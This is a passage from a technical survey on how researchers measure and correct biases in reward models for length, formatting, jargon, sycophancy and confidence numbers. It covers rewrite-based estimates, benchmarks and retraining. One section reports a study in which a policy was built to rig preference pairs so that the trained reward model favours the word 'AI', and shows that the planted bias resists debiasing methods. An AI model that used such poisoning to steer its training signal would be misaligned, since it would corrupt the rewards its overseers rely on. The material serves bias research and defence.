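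Rewriting a response to change its sentiment can also change its factual claims, as a sample from Reber and colleagues' test of positive and negative sentiment shows. The original response lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do for a student. GPT-4o changed this to "unable to" to make the response negative, then restored the positive claim in a second rewrite. The reward model gave the original a score of 0.107, the negative version 0.039 and the second rewrite 0.109. The estimated effect is about 0.07 whether the negative version is compared with the original or with the second rewrite, but the lower score may reflect the false claim rather than the negative sentiment. Rewriting twice can't correct for this because the facts change back along with the sentiment.

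Additivity can also fail. Suppose complex wording adds 0.5 points to the reward in tidy text but only 0.1 in text full of typos. RATE compares two tidy texts, so it returns 0.5 even if every original response is full of typos. That figure is probably more useful for predicting what a policy will learn, since policies usually write tidy text, but it isn't the effect of complex wording in the dataset's responses.

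Research on repeated paraphrasing gives some support for comparing two rewrites. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models paraphrased a human-written text and then their own output, for 15 rounds. The original was hard to predict from its first paraphrase, but in later rounds it quickly became easier to predict each text from its paraphrase. So most of the irreversible change happens when a language model first replaces human wording, and RATE leaves that step out of its comparison.

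But the paraphrases also began to alternate, each one resembling the text two rounds earlier. For GPT-4o, the average similarity between texts two rounds apart was 0.81, where 1 means identical. First and second rewrites might therefore differ in wording even when the attribute has no effect. If second rewrites scored higher for this reason, the ATT estimate would be too high and the ATU estimate too low. A third rewrite, which Reber and colleagues did not include, would be a useful check. The second rewrite should outscore the third by about as much as it outscores the first.

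### Tests with planted correlations

To check RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. The classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT, scores how positive a film review is. Because it is very accurate, they assumed that length has almost no effect on the score.

They then selected about 9,000 IMDB reviews in 11 mixtures. In the most balanced mixture, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the most extreme, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the mixtures became less balanced, the naive estimate grew into a large apparent effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. The classifier was the same throughout, so the growth in the naive estimate came entirely from the choice of reviews.

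They did the same with HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people have rated for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. Using 5,148 responses, they estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores as they increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate rose with the correlation. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates both stayed nearly constant, with the double-rewrite estimate varying less. This is weaker evidence than the sentiment test because nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, and an estimator with a constant error would look just as stable.

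Another test changed whether a review begins with a vowel, which has nothing to do with its quality. Some reviews contained many typos. ArmoRM gave 0.064 to one that began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date". GPT-4o replaced "Imagine" with "Picture" and corrected the spelling, which raised the score to 0.096. Rewriting that version to begin with "Imagine" again gave a score of 0.095. The opening vowel appears to lower the score by 0.032 points when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but by only 0.001 when the two rewrites are compared.

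### Results for real reward models

Reber and colleagues applied both the naive method and RATE to the public reward models FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM. The company NCSOFT designed OffsetBias to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX. The data included IMDB, HelpSteer and ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

The naive estimate overstated the length bias of FsfairX, but RATE still found some. It also found that OffsetBias had removed this bias but now penalised complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity. The smaller estimate for FsfairX is compatible with the accuracy gap that Shinoda and colleagues found, since length may not be the only cause of that gap.

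For length on ELI5, with ArmoRM as the reward model, the estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU differed greatly between one rewrite and two. Reber and colleagues found similar discrepancies for other attributes and datasets. Their eight randomly chosen ELI5 examples show where the difference comes from. The table gives the average estimated effect of a longer answer on the ArmoRM score in those examples.

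| Original answer | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Short (4 examples) | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Long (4 examples) | 0.009 | 0.000 |

Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but they illustrate the problem. One of the short answers, about the history of first-person shooter games, began without capital letters. GPT-4o turned it into standard prose while lengthening it, and the score rose by 0.038. Shortening it again lowered the score by only 0.007, so most of the increase had little to do with length.

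Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same double rewrite to test length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, amplified the feature in each response, and then rewrote the result to create a new baseline. All the original responses were ordinary ones, so the design measures an effect on the untreated, not the ATT. They also asked people to judge the rewritten pairs.

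A rewrite meant to change only length can change other attributes too, as in an example about exercise. The short version states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, and replaces plain claims with "may experience". If a reward model scores the long version higher, the cause could be length, detail or hedging. If the rewrite back to a short version removes the added details, the double-rewrite estimate of the effect of length will also include the effect of those details.

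### Vague instructions and failed rewrites

The instruction to the rewriting model defines the attribute. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification" produce different rewrites, so the two instructions measure different attributes. An estimate for "helpfulness" therefore applies to the specific instruction used and the language model that followed it. Reber and colleagues recommend repeatedly reading samples of the rewrites and revising the instruction.

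Some attributes don't apply to some responses. When a user asked how to fold clothes uniformly, the original response neutrally asked whether the clothes should be "always the same size" or "perfectly square". Two rewrites for sentiment changed these phrases to "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases and kept only the datasets where the attribute was consistently well defined.

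GPT-4o also tended to answer responses that were phrased as questions instead of rewriting them. When it was asked to make a request for clarification about "task rabbit" more positive, it explained the service, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. Reber and colleagues added an instruction not to answer questions. They also warn that language models with safety training tend not to make a response less helpful when asked to.

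A more serious failure occurs when the first rewrite deletes something that the second cannot restore. In one HelpSteer example, the user asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response named five. The less helpful rewrite was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." The second rewrite added a cheerful opening but no songs. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but 0.009 when the two rewrites are compared. The first estimate is better here, because the second compares two unhelpful responses. The rewriting model had no access to the user's prompt, which made the songs harder to restore. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that it matters more for helpfulness than for sentiment or length.

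Rewrites that change nothing cause a similar error. ArmoRM gave all three versions of one HelpSteer response about a Bible story a score of 0.15391, which suggests that GPT-4o returned the text unchanged. Such a response adds an effect of zero to the average, however biased the reward model is. If a fifth of the rewrites fail this way, an effect of 0.5 will appear as 0.4.

### Checking the rewrites

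A basic check is whether the rewrite changed the attribute at all. In the vowel test, GPT-4o changed "Up until the last 20 minutes" to "Until the last 20 minutes", which still begins with a vowel. A short program would catch this mistake, but checking tone or complexity requires a classifier or human readers.

Checking that nothing else changed is harder, because nobody can list everything that might. In *VoirDire*, which deals with language models that act as judges, Shin and Sala (2026) required that a more concise version of a text preserve its claims, sentiment and numbers, and they kept only pairs that passed automatic checks. According to their theoretical analysis, the random error from a limited number of pairs and the systematic error from imperfect rewrites must both be small compared with the effect under study.

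Discarding failed rewrites can skew the estimate. If long technical answers fail the checks most often, the estimate will mainly describe short, simple ones. A team should therefore report how many pairs it discarded and of what kind. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a sensitivity measure that assigns zero when a response has no valid rewrite, which makes an untested response look like one with no bias.

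The measure in *DynaCF* also uses only one rewrite. A language model neutralises the formatting, wordiness or tone of the chosen response, and the researchers record the absolute change in its score margin over the unchanged rejected response. The rejected response's score cancels, so the measure equals the absolute difference between the scores of the original and the rewrite. It therefore includes the full effect of any unintended changes. Taking absolute values also prevents random errors from cancelling. If rewriting raises half of the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average change is zero but the average absolute change is 0.2.

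With RATE, a team can estimate how much off-target changes affect the score by comparing each original with its second rewrite. Both should have the same attribute value, so perfect rewrites would score the same as the originals. In the typo example, the difference is 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8, which is exactly how much the corrections added to the score. A large average difference is a reason to distrust single rewrites. An average near zero is only mildly reassuring, because improvements and damage can cancel each other.

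Different results for adding and removing an attribute are another warning sign. He and colleagues tested both directions, using a single rewrite each time. For the reward model FsfairX, 65.3% of the best explainer's proposals passed the addition test and 58.6% passed the removal test. The rewriting model may have caused this gap by improving whatever it edits, but the reward model could also actually respond more to additions.

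### When a mechanical edit is better

If a program can change the attribute, a language model is usually unnecessary. Removing the markers for bold text or inserting a fixed sentence leaves every other character in place. Shin and Sala used mechanical edits alongside rewrites, for example adding formatting marks or swapping the order of two candidate answers. Mechanical edits are also free and repeatable, whereas RATE needs two calls to a language model for every response. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews in both directions.

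Layout is a borderline case for editing by program. A program can turn a sentence that lists three benefits of exercise into three numbered items, but removing the bullets from a list may leave disconnected fragments. A reward model should penalise those fragments, so the comparison would overstate its preference for lists. One solution is to have a language model write every item as a complete sentence first. A program can then produce both the list and the paragraph from the same words.

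Length is harder to change mechanically. Repeating a sentence or adding filler also makes a response repetitive, and cutting the response off halfway removes content. These edits can test particular questions about length bias, such as whether padding can raise a score, but researchers need rewrites to study the difference between a concise and a wordy explanation.

When neither method works well, researchers can go back to unmodified responses and adjust for their other features. Lin and colleagues developed such a method for effects on human readers, but a reward model's score could take the place of the readers' reactions. The method predicts the outcome from the text and also gives extra weight to texts whose attribute value is unusual given the rest of their content. The estimate is unbiased if either the prediction or the weights are correct. Any feature missing from the numerical description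 of the text can still act as a confound, so Lin and colleagues calculate a range:

estimate ± σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome, and ν is the typical size of the weights. C_Y and C_D are the researcher's assumptions about how strongly the missing features affect the outcome and the weights. With an estimate of 0.5, σ = 1 and ν = 2, the range includes zero once C_Y × C_D reaches 0.25. A more detailed description of the text reduces σ but tends to increase ν, because it makes the attribute easier to predict from everything else. If nearly all texts of one kind have the attribute, the few that lack it get very large weights and can dominate the estimate.

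## Checking sensitivity to format and length against human judgement and correct answers

To decide whether an effect measured with rewrites is an error, researchers mainly check which version people prefer or which answer is correct.

Human judgements can be collected for any kind of response, including a poem or a condolence letter, but labellers tend to favour long answers and agreement with the user. A reward model with exactly the same preferences would show no error when measured against their judgements. Correctness doesn't depend on taste, but it can be checked only for tasks such as arithmetic, code and factual questions. It also doesn't distinguish a concise correct answer from a padded one.

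### Bold text, lists, links and emojis

Early tests of formatting didn't compare models against either human judgement or correct answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected responses from seven language models, picked out those with a particular pattern, such as bold text, and removed the pattern. This gave 200 pairs for each pattern. The table shows how often each model tested preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

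| Model | Bold text | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

All four favour bold text, but they disagree about emojis and links. OffsetBias, the debiased version of FsfairX, has a weaker preference for bold text but a stronger one for lists. Zhang and colleagues point out that the debiasing did not target formatting.

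Zhang and colleagues treated 50% as the unbiased result, which is right only if formatting has no value to the reader. If bold text makes an answer easier to use, a good reward model should prefer it more than 50% of the time. To see what people prefer, they examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers. The preferred answers more often had bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and averaged 192 words against 160 for the others. People did not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links.

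This human evidence is correlational, because a better language model may write more accurate answers and also use more bold text. Arena, as the website is now called, tries to separate the two by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model that it fits to the votes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in headers + …)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two language models, and further terms cover bold text and lists. The weights w still don't isolate the effect of style, because when a language model gives a longer answer than usual, the answer may also be more complete, and w₁ will include the value of the extra content.

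### Human choices between rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge their double rewrites for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, so people and reward models compared the same texts. They define a vague response as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about research on language processing and generated 22 more. Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie, and the majority decided. The researchers recruited judges online for all but the vagueness pairs, which they judged themselves because the questions required expertise.

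They report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher

miscalibration rate = share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority prefer different versions

The human skew is the share of pairs in which the majority prefers the version with more of the feature. Suppose that a reward model and a group of people compare five pairs:

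| Pair | Reward model prefers | Majority prefers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jargon | Jargon | Yes |
| 2 | Jargon | Plain | No |
| 3 | Jargon | Plain | No |
| 4 | Plain | Jargon | No |
| 5 | Plain | Plain | Yes |

The reward model's skew is 60%, the human skew is 40%, and the miscalibration rate is 60%. If the majority had preferred jargon in pairs 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 4, the human skew would still be 40%, but the miscalibration rate would be 20%. A reward model and human annotators can therefore have similar skews but often disagree about individual pairs.

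Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data. On average, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, respectively. The models' 47.5% would look unbiased by the 50% criterion, and only the comparison with people reveals a problem. People's dislike of the longer versions also suggests that when longer answers win on Chatbot Arena, they win partly because of their content.

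The miscalibration rate for jargon was over 50%. If the reward models had chosen at random with the same skew, they would have disagreed with the human majority in 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49% of pairs. The reward models were therefore no better than random choices with the same skew at predicting which uses of jargon people would accept.

For structure, the miscalibration rate was only 12.6%. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often, so by the human standard this strong preference for lists is hardly an error. However, two judges who chose independently and each preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time would disagree in only 19% of pairs. The low miscalibration rate is therefore weak evidence that the reward models' preference for lists depends on whether a list is appropriate.

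Vagueness had a skew of about 61% and a miscalibration rate of over 50%, but vagueness alone may not be the cause. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific response is ordinary prose, while the vague one consists of short items under eight labels, such as "Data Utilization". The reward models' preference for structure could explain part of their preference for vague responses like this one.

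Whether a reward model seems too sycophantic can depend on the standard used. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people preferred the more agreeable version about half the time, while three general-purpose language models used as judges preferred it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The reward models preferred it less often than people did, so by the human standard they were not too sycophantic. But the reward models in Fein and colleagues' experiment often agreed with a user's wrong suggestion on questions with known answers. The two studies used different reward models and different forms of agreement, but a comparison with human preference could not have revealed this error if people also like being agreed with.

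The human verdicts are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues excluded pairs without a majority for either version, then scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. Agreement averaged 85.7% for vagueness but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or somewhat less if they could also declare ties. The majority verdict on a single length pair is therefore a poor guide to what another group would choose, and even an ideal reward model would have a high miscalibration rate. The human skew is more reliable because it averages over many pairs. With 89 usable pairs, the 33.7% for length has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is well below 60.1% even after allowing for that error.

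### The link to training data and a remedy

To see where the preferences might have come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. But in the rewritten pairs, people usually rejected jargon. One explanation is that responses with jargon in the training data also tended to be better in other ways, and the reward models learned to score the jargon itself more highly.

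Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices made on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. The correlations are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since the preferences could also have come from the underlying language models.

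Their remedy is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training pairs designed to break the link between a feature and the chosen response. They start with pairs in which neither response has the feature, then use GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response only. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 new examples. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

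| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, and agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The confidence intervals are probably too wide, because the calculation treats the results before and after training as independent samples even though they come from the same pairs. For length, the skew moved towards the human figure but the miscalibration rate hardly changed, which is expected when individual human verdicts are so noisy.

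Structure and sycophancy show the danger of correcting a reward model's skew without comparing it with people's. The models' skew for structure already matched people's, and their skew for sycophancy was lower, so training them to dislike these features could only move both skews away from the human ones.

The new pairs also introduce a possible confound, because GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected responses and a reward model could learn to penalise traces of its rewriting. Such a penalty can't easily explain the improvements in the table, since both responses in each test pair were GPT-4o rewrites. It could still affect how the reward model scores ordinary responses.

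### Crossing correctness with style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used correctness as the standard. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect response. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into a correct response, and people checked the result. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to pick one right and one wrong. The safety prompts include harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound alarming, which it should answer.

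GPT-4o then produced every response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headers and bold. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which Liu and colleagues sort by difficulty:

| Style of the correct response | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
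|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model unaffected by style would be equally accurate on easy, normal and hard pairs. A model that scored responses only on style, with higher scores for more elaborate ones, would be 100% accurate on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore measures the influence of style, and normal accuracy measures how often the model scores the correct response higher when the styles match.

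The best reward model in the original comparison, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored below 50% on hard pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports much higher hard accuracy for the next generation. However, careful data selection seems to matter, since ordinary Bradley-Terry training can still produce a strong style bias. *DynaCF* (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry baseline on Qwen3-4B, and that baseline had the largest gap in the table below.

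| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 50.0 |

The older Skywork model could recognise correct answers, as its normal accuracy of 74.7% shows, but style often outweighed correctness on hard pairs, where its accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR, a DPO model, had the opposite bias and did best when the correct response was plainer.

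Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. OffsetBias, for example, scored 50.2% on hard pairs in Liu and colleagues' results and 56.9% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The four domains also differ greatly in size, but *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the official overall score as their plain average, so the 129 chat prompts count as much as the 529 mathematics prompts.

Asking a model to explain its judgement does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can pick a winner by length or style and then invent reasons for the choice. They trained reward models to write out criteria and compare the two responses on each before choosing. The best, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 75.7% overall, against 82.6% for the Skywork model built on the same base. The two had different training data,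 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out criteria.

RM-Bench does not control length perfectly. In the chat domain, the detailed incorrect responses average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a bias towards length can lower normal accuracy too. The concise versions are summaries, averaging 40 tokens in chat, and leave out a lot of accurate information. A reader might reasonably prefer 400 tokens with one mistake to 40 tokens without any, but the benchmark counts that preference as an error.

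### Changes that should preserve the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) keeps RewardBench's labels and alters the text in 28 ways. Some changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and response. Others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors. The rest target a particular domain, such as renaming the variables in a program without changing what it does.

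A response with stray quotation marks is arguably worse, so a lower score doesn't prove that the reward model made an error. Wu and colleagues therefore look mainly at rankings, because the better of two responses should still rank higher when both receive the same quotation marks.

Accuracy fell substantially across the ten leading reward models tested and across types of change. Of the seven models that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. Some drops could occur without bias, because typing errors can hide the detail that makes one response better. But losing information would only push accuracy towards 50%. Several results were below 50%, which requires something that systematically favours the wrong response.

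In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every chosen solution puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, while every rejected solution puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case, which shows that part of the original accuracy had come from recognising the format.

They also trained a more robust reward model by adding a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

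loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the human rating, y′ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets the strength of the penalty. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the drop in accuracy after the changes shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that improvement came from a lower starting point, since accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered questions rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, which is a fairer measure of the benefit.

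*HARVE* (2026), a newer test, changes only one of the two responses. It reports how often eight open reward models score a sound response above a version altered to exploit superficial preferences. The averages range from 67.5% to 84.1%, but some kinds of alteration are far more effective than others. When the alteration removed hedges, FsfairX preferred the sound response in 40.0% of pairs and a small GRM model in only 21.4%. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 did worse than several smaller models on most kinds of alteration.

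### Verbose solutions to mathematics problems

Fein and colleagues tested length with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate 100 solutions to each problem, then sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then used the same model to rewrite each correct solution with more explanation and context but the same answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

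They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the same incorrect one, first using the concise version of the correct solution and then the verbose version. By their standard, the extra length should not change which solution scores higher.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
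| Skywork, built on Llama | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, smallest | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The older DeBERTa model performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct solution when it was much longer. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. A researcher who relied on earlier work and tested only for a preference for length would have missed the newer models' bias and mistaken DeBERTa's 83.7% score for mathematical ability.

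The design leaves out verbose incorrect solutions. Pairing these with concise correct ones would test the interpretation. If it is right, DeBERTa should fall well below 50% and the newer models should improve. Each verbose version is also a single rewrite by a fairly small language model, which may have introduced mistakes or repetition.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. They did not test this by retraining, but other attempts to correct length bias have had similar side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two such methods weakened the link between length and score but lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Shinoda and colleagues found that existing debiasing methods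 raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs and lowered it on the easy ones. A correction has this effect when it lowers the scores of elaborate responses without making the reward model better at recognising correct ones.

The direction of the bias can differ between tests of the same reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 13.9 points lower on GSM8K when the correct solution is longer, but 21.8 points higher on RM-Bench when the correct response is the more elaborate one. RM-Bench varies Markdown as well as length, and it compares full answers with summaries. In the GSM8K test, even the concise solution is complete, and the extra 300 words are mostly padding. A reward model could favour detail up to a point and penalise it beyond that, so a test of length bias needs several lengths and should use the kind of task the reward model will be used for.

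## Retraining the reward model or editing its activations

The tests described so far change a reward model's input text. They can show that a cue changes the score, but not where the bias came from or how the model represents it. To study those questions, researchers change the reward model itself by training it on different data, building it on a different language model, or editing the activations from which it computes the score.

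### A keyword planted in the preference pairs

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, produced a reward model that favours the word "AI", even though the labellers did not favour it. They first trained a language model to respond to prompts containing the phrase "can you" with either accurate, safe answers full of the word "AI" or harmful answers without it. They then sampled four of the model's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best response to each prompt with the worst.

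In 41.21% of the pairs only the chosen response contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. So when exactly one response had the keyword, it was the chosen one 99.7% of the time. But when GPT-4.1 was given pairs that differed mainly in the keyword, it picked the version without it 79.4% of the time. Twenty people who labelled about 1,000 of the prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

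Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's pairs and tested it on 1,000 new prompts. For each prompt, they told GPT-4.1-mini to write two answers that were equally helpful, safe and long, but to use "AI" often in one of them. The answers with the keyword scored 5.84 on average and the others 5.23. The reward model preferred the answer with the keyword in 76.9% of pairs.

The two answers may differ in more than the keyword. For example, GPT-4.1-mini may have written better answers when it had to include the keyword. If so, reward models that were not trained on the rigged pairs should also score those answers higher. Four outside reward models did so in only 12.9% to 30.3% of the pairs, so general quality is a poor explanation for the 76.9%.

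Besides their preference pairs, the outside models differ from the rigged one in other ways, such as their base models. A closer control would keep the same base model and pairs but delete "AI" from the chosen responses before training. Hahm and colleagues did something similar when they mixed rigged pairs into an ordinary dataset. When 5% of the pairs were rigged, best-of-N sampling increased the share of responses with the keyword about as much as when all of them were. Reward models built on two ordinary language models also learned enough from the rigged pairs to push policies towards the keyword, so the effect doesn't require a rigged starting point.

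The experiment also shows that a naive estimate can be far off. Among responses sampled from the rigged policy, those with the keyword scored 8.48 points higher than those without it, about 14 times the 0.61-point difference in the matched pairs. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the outside models, responses with the keyword scored 31 points higher in the policy's samples but 4.5 points lower in the matched pairs. The Skywork model scored them higher in the samples because their answers were also better.

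Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the rigged data using three methods designed to resist spurious features, but the models still preferred the keyword in 62.6%, 87.0% and 96.8% of the matched pairs. RRM, the method with the lowest figure, adds pairs in which a good response to one prompt is the rejected response to another, so the keyword appears more often in rejected responses. Almost nothing in the original pairs distinguishes a preference for good answers from a preference for good answers that mention AI.

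These results show that preference pairs can create a keyword bias. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between keyword and quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Preference pairs are therefore one of several possible origins of a bias found in a public reward model.

### Biases from the base model

A reward model's biases may also come from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, mentioned earlier, researchers built one reward model on Llama 3.2 3B and another on Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, loss and training settings. After every 1,000 steps, they scored the whole vocabulary as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. They then compared the ranks of two groups of words from psychological research, one about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom",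 and the other about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

The Llama-based model ranked the achievement words higher and the relationship words lower than the Gemma-based model did. During training on about 77,000 Skywork pairs, this gap narrowed over roughly the first third and then stayed about constant. Runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset suggest that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 pairs. Even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen-based model.

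The original language models show the same split in the probabilities they give to these words, and so do the versions that had gone through only pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The split is therefore more likely to come from pretraining than from the later instruction tuning.

The design detects only biases that differ between base models. If Llama and Gemma had both acquired a preference for confident prose from similar web text, their reward models would share it and the comparison would not reveal it. The runs also tested words for human values, not confidence statements or formatting. To find the origin of a confidence bias, a team could train reward models from several base models on several sets of preference pairs, then test each with responses that are identical except for their numbers. Differences between reward models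 trained on the same pairs would come from the base model, and differences between those built on the same base model would come from the pairs.

### Retraining with random confidence numbers

Leng and colleagues retrained reward models to correct a bias, not to find its origin. They took an existing reward model and trained it further on preference pairs with the confidence-query prompt added. Each response appeared once with a random high number and once with a random low one. The loss, averaged over all pairs, is

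loss = −ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where r(chosen, high) is the score of the chosen response with a high confidence number. The first term is small if the high number raises the score of a chosen response, and the second is small if it lowers the score of a rejected one.

Both terms compare a response with itself, so the reward model can't reduce the loss by recognising length, tone or correctness alone. It also gains nothing from a uniform preference. Suppose a high number adds m points to every response, chosen or rejected. The loss is then

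−ln σ(m) − ln σ(−m)

which is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1.39. A uniform preference for high numbers of one point raises the loss to 1.63, and so does a uniform preference for low numbers. To get below 1.39, the reward model has to respond to the number differently depending on the response. If a high number adds one point to chosen responses and subtracts one from rejected ones, the loss falls to 0.63.

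Before this training, Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture preferred the high confidence number on 94% of the rejected RewardBench responses. Afterwards it tended to prefer the low one. On the original responses, which have no confidence numbers, it separated chosen from rejected about as well as before. The loss does not directly preserve this ability, because it has no term that compares a chosen response with a rejected one.

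The change on rejected responses would mean little if the reward model now preferred low numbers everywhere. The loss discourages this because its first term requires a preference for high numbers on chosen responses. A test of the retrained model therefore has to include both kinds of response, and the retraining has succeeded if the model prefers high numbers on chosen responses and low numbers on rejected ones.

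The retraining data used the same prompt and format as the test, so the model may have learned to penalize "Confidence: 9" after a weak answer without learning anything about confidence in general. Tests with "confidence: high", a reversed scale or an ordinary hedge would show how far the correction generalizes.

The success of the retraining is also weak evidence about the bias's origin, because the new examples would counteract a preference for high numbers whether it came from pretraining, reviews in the preference data or somewhere else.

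### Removing a direction from the activations

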